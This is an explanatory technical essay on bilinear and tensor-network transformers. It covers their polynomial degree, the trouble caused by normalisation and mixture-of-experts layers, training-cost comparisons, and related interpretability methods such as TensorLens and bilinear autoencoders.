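In an attention layer, each position i in the text produces a query vector qᵢ, and each position j up to i produces a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. All three are linear functions of the residual stream at their position. The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ scores how relevant position j is to position i. Softmax turns these scores into weights by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The output at i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

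Exponentials and division both take the layer outside the polynomials. Bilinear attention, in the form that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use, adds a second set of queries and keys and multiplies the two scores:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ)(q′ᵢ · k′ⱼ) vⱼ.

Each score contains one factor from position i and one from position j. The product of two scores therefore has degree four, and multiplying by the value raises it to five. If every position held a single number and all the weights were 1, the output would be Σⱼ xᵢ²xⱼ³. The causal mask and rotary embeddings, two other standard parts of attention, don't change the degree because they don't depend on the words in the text. The mask stops a position from reading later ones, and rotary embeddings rotate queries and keys by an angle set by their position.

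Removing softmax can also save computation. A product of two dot products equals a single dot product between two longer vectors, one holding the pairwise products of query entries and the other those of key entries. The network can therefore keep a running sum over the keys and values instead of comparing each new position with all the earlier ones. Riggs calculates that bilinear attention needs fewer operations once a text is longer than d² tokens, where d is the width of an attention head (16,384 tokens for d = 128). However, the layer is less expressive, because its table of attention weights (before masking) has rank at most d², while softmax has no such limit.

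### What a degree of a trillion rules out

A transformer block is an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. With bilinear versions of both, a block multiplies the degree by ten, as in the model of Tongloy and colleagues. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use as a test case, has twelve blocks, so a bilinear network of the same depth has a nominal degree of 10¹². Some of the methods from earlier sections are unworkable at this degree, while others are barely affected.

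| Method | Work for twelve blocks |
|---|---|
| Exact output along a line | About 10¹² forward passes |
| Exact attribution | 5 × 10¹¹ gradients |
| Random test for identical networks | One run of each network in exact arithmetic, with inputs drawn from 10¹⁸ values |
| Total contribution of each degree up to K | Depends on K and the number of layers |
| Layerwise tensor similarity | One update per layer |

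The random test has at most a one-in-a-million chance of missing a difference here, and the only extra computation is arithmetic with longer numbers. Tensor similarity also avoids the problem, because its recursion never builds the tensor of the whole network. But Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write out the update only for bilinear layers. Each update is more complicated for an attention layer, which has five input slots that can be ordered in 120 ways, compared with two slots and two orderings for a bilinear layer.

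ODT is harder to carry over, because it writes out each layer's tensor in full. At width 256, an attention layer's tensor would have 256⁶ entries, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. A version for attention would have to work with the smaller matrices directly. Its error bound would still be useless, because the unfolded tree of twelve blocks contains more than a trillion copies of the bonds. The bound would guarantee a total change below 10% only if each bond lost less than one part in a hundred trillion of its squared norm.

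The degree also means something different for text than for images. The input at each position is a list of indicators, one for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word that is there and 0 for the rest. Squaring an indicator doesn't change it, so a term with many factors may involve only a few words. In a bilinear attention layer, every term has degree five but involves at most two positions. After two attention layers, a term involves at most seven positions, because the second layer multiplies five copies of the stream, taken from two positions, and each copy can bring in one more.

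In the two-layer attention-only model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained, every term involves at most seven of the 512 tokens in the text (leaving aside the final scaling), although the nominal degree is 25. This restricts what the model can compute. If each block has both attention and an MLP, the limit is 3 tokens after one block, 23 after two, 223 after three and 2,223 after four.

GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at once. Any function of 1,024 tokens, including the one an ordinary softmax transformer computes, is a sum of terms that each involve at most 1,024 of them, so the degree limit rules out no such function from the fourth block on. The weights of a twelve-block bilinear transformer still restrict its function severely, but we can't infer anything about its behavior on text from its finite degree alone.

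### Which parts are not polynomials

Large networks usually rescale the residual stream before each layer, and this is especially important for bilinear ones. Doubling the stream multiplies the output of a bilinear MLP by 4 and that of bilinear attention by 32. Over two blocks, the highest-degree terms grow with the hundredth power of the input, so increasing the input by 10% makes them almost 14,000 times as large.

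The usual remedy is RMSNorm, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries. LayerNorm is similar but subtracts the mean first. Riggs's models use RMSNorm and also normalise the queries and keys. He acknowledges that normalising the queries and keys puts a small part of the model outside the tensor-network framework. But he says RMSNorm itself can be treated as a tensor network, and refers to a forthcoming explanation by Dooms.

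Taken literally, this can't be right if a tensor network means a polynomial. However large its input, RMSNorm's output never exceeds a fixed length, whereas every polynomial that isn't constant grows without limit along some line. But there is a weaker version of the claim that works. Let s be the root mean square of x. A bilinear layer B without a constant input then gives

x + B(x/s, x/s) = (s²x + B(x, x)) / s².

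Since s² is an average of squares, the top and bottom of this fraction are both polynomials, and each can be stored as a tensor network. Two such fractions a/b and c/d are equal exactly when ad = bc, so one could still use the random test to compare two networks.

Even this weaker version has problems in a full transformer. In bilinear attention, the vector from position j occurs three times, which produces s³ and leaves a square root. A constant input also leaves a square root, because it creates linear terms with a single factor of 1/s. Each position also has its own s, so putting a sum over 500 positions on a common denominator means multiplying 500 different factors. The forthcoming explanation may use a broader definition of a tensor network, but the guarantees that depend on a finite degree would not automatically carry over to it.

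Mixture-of-experts layers, which many of the largest language models use, cause a different problem. A router sends each token to a few of the layer's MLPs, called experts. Each expert can be bilinear, but the choice between them is a switch, much like the mask of a ReLU layer. With two of eight experts active in each of twelve layers, there are 28 possible pairs per layer and about 2 × 10¹⁷ routes for a single token. Riggs agrees that these layers are not tensor networks, but he thinks most of the benefits would remain. For any fixed choice of experts, their part of the calculation is still polynomial. But agreement between two such networks on one region of inputs no longer proves agreement everywhere, because another region may use different experts.

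### Ways to keep the network exact

The simplest workaround is a fixed scale, which Dooms and colleagues folded into the weights of their house-number classifier. This keeps the network exactly polynomial but cannot correct for an unusually large input.

The two-layer language model has no internal normalisation. Just before the final readout, the model divides the whole sequence by one number, the root mean square of the stream at the first token. The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting the stream at that position, so the divisor depends only on the first token and can take at most 4,096 values, the size of the model's vocabulary. For any given first token, the output scores are exactly polynomial, and the divisor changes only how confident the predictions are, not the ranking of possible next words. This works well for two layers, but it does not stop the stream from growing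 inside a deep network.

One could also train with normalisation and remove it later. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) does this for models up to GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, by fine-tuning while removing one normalisation layer at a time. The resulting models' internals are similar but not identical to those of the originals. The models still contain softmax and a standard activation function, so they aren't polynomials. Riggs also doubts that the result would extend to bilinear or gated layers, because such layers have no global Lipschitz constant.

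No published language model seems to combine large size with an exact polynomial form:

| Model | MLP | Attention | Normalisation | Exact polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House-number classifier | Bilinear | None | Fixed scale | Yes |
| Two-layer language model, 2.9 million parameters | None | Bilinear | First token only | For each first token |
| Riggs's model, about 500 million parameters | Bilinear | Bilinear | RMSNorm, queries and keys | No |

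### What the architecture costs

Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of MLP (bilinear or SwiGLU, the gated layer in many current models) and attention (bilinear or softmax). He then compared how much training each needed to reach the same loss. Making both the MLP and the attention bilinear required 4% more batches. Nearly all of that increase came from the attention, since swapping the MLP made almost no difference.

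This comparison has several weaknesses. Bilinear attention uses twice as many query and key matrices, which gave those models about 10% more parameters. Softmax also ran faster because its code is highly optimised, but Riggs counted both as equally fast per step, assuming someone could write similar code for the bilinear version. In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear variants did much worse. He suspects this was because the training settings he started from had been tuned for softmax at that size. Allowing for these weaknesses, he estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax.

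Dooms and colleagues cite a different figure, a 6% loss of sample efficiency, from Pearce and colleagues, who replaced only the MLPs in a six-layer transformer of about 30 million parameters trained on children's stories. The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer passes over the data. With equal training time, the losses were practically the same, 1.336 for SwiGLU and 1.337 for the bilinear model. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and neither shows how the gap would change in a much larger model.

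It may also be possible to convert an existing model. The nonlinear function in SwiGLU has a parameter β, and setting β to 0 makes the function linear and the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to 0 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens of further training, and then trained it on another 280 million. Its loss ended up about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same extra training without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion took 400 million tokens in total, compared with 3 trillion for the original training. It makes each MLP readable as a table of coefficients, but not the whole network, because the softmax attention and normalisation remain.

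### How far interpretation has got

In September 2026, Riggs wrote that he could not yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small. He was trying to reverse-engineer a language task and some toy algorithmic tasks, and found it very hard despite the mathematical advantages. He doesn't expect it would help to multiply out the terms, as Redwood tried to do, because the number of terms grows exponentially here too. He estimates that perhaps four or five people are working on the problem full time. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* likewise counts only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse multilinear structure to interpret language models.

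One of his reasons for continuing is that bilinear networks are the easier case, so researchers who can't explain a task there are confused about something more basic than activation functions. This is a good argument for using them as a test bed, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues make a similar one. A method that fails on a bilinear transformer will probably fail on a harder architecture too, but a method that succeeds may depend on the polynomial form and be useless for anything else.

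Riggs also argues that interpretable models would be valuable even if they never matched the most capable ones. A mistake in a mathematical proof does little harm if a computer can check the proof, but a self-driving car has to be reliable. He imagines smaller models that each do one job and that people understand well enough to trust. Understanding biological models could also reveal how genes regulate one another. All of this depends on solving the interpretation problem first, and Riggs says he can't present tensor transformers as a safe alternative until he can interpret one.

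### Describing an ordinary transformer one input at a time

Other researchers use tensors to describe unmodified transformers. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) runs a model on a text and fixes every nonlinear part at the value it took. The attention weights become fixed numbers, as in the framework of Elhage and colleagues, and so do the divisors in LayerNorm. An activation function φ becomes multiplication by the fixed ratio φ(z)/z. Every layer is then linear, and multiplying the layers together gives one large table that links each entry of the input to each entry of the output.

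This table reproduces the model's output exactly for the chosen text, apart from bias terms, which the method handles separately. It generally doesn't for other texts. For example, the same procedure could write x³ as x² · x and freeze the factor x². At x = 2 the frozen factor is 4, and 4 · 2 gives the correct answer of 8. At x = 3 the same factor gives 12, but the correct answer is 27. Which input gets the credit also depends on which factor is fixed. Fixing x₂ in the product x₁x₂ gives all the credit to x₁, and fixing x₁ instead gives it all to x₂. TensorLens fixes the attention weights, so it gives a word no credit for changing where the model attends.

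Atad and colleagues prove a bound on the table's error when the text changes slightly. The bound is the size of the table times the size of the change, plus the amount by which the model's true output changes. Predicting that the output stays the same would have an error equal to the second term alone, so the bound can't show that the table is better than this trivial prediction.

The experiments are more encouraging. Atad and colleagues used the table to rank the parts of an input, deleted the highest-ranked ones and measured how much the model's internal state changed. On image models and on BERT, a text model that reads in both directions, this ranking identified influential parts better than earlier ways of combining attention patterns. The results were less clear on models that predict the next word. In another test, they averaged the tables from three examples of a relation, such as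 teacher to school, and applied the average to new examples. For most relations, it matched the answers of a 1-billion-parameter model more often than an earlier linear method did, so the tables capture something that holds beyond a single text.

Fixing one copy of a bilinear layer's input x also leaves a linear map, B(x, ·), but the layer's weights determine how that map changes with x. TensorLens gives a linear map without a rule for how it changes with the input, so finding out what happens on another text requires running the model again. Memory limited the experiments to models of about a billion parameters and moderate text lengths.

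### Fitting quadratics to a model's activity

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) applies bilinear layers to an existing model in another way. Like a sparse autoencoder, its method learns a dictionary of features from recorded activity, but each feature is a quadratic function of the activity vector x instead of a single direction. One feature can then respond to a curved region, such as an ellipsoid, which standard sparse autoencoders tend to split into many features.

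The method was tested on language models including Qwen 3.5. Among the hand-picked examples, one feature responds to years, another responds to words connected with the United States, and a third is positive on "for example" and "for instance" but negative on "for" in other contexts. Features that combine several squared directions reconstructed the activity better than features with only one. Autoencoders with different built-in assumptions learned different dictionaries but found the same overall subspace, which suggests that the subspace is a property of the language model and not just a product of the method.

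The autoencoder reconstructs the table of products xxᵀ rather than x itself, so it cannot distinguish x from −x. This is convenient when opposite directions belong to one concept, but it loses information when the sign affects the meaning.

One can read the shape of each feature from its coefficients without running any data, as with a bilinear layer. But the autoencoder learned these coefficients from recorded activity, so they describe where the activity of Qwen 3.5 tends to lie, not which weights put it there or what later layers do with it. If anyone could read the network polynomial, it would show both for every input.
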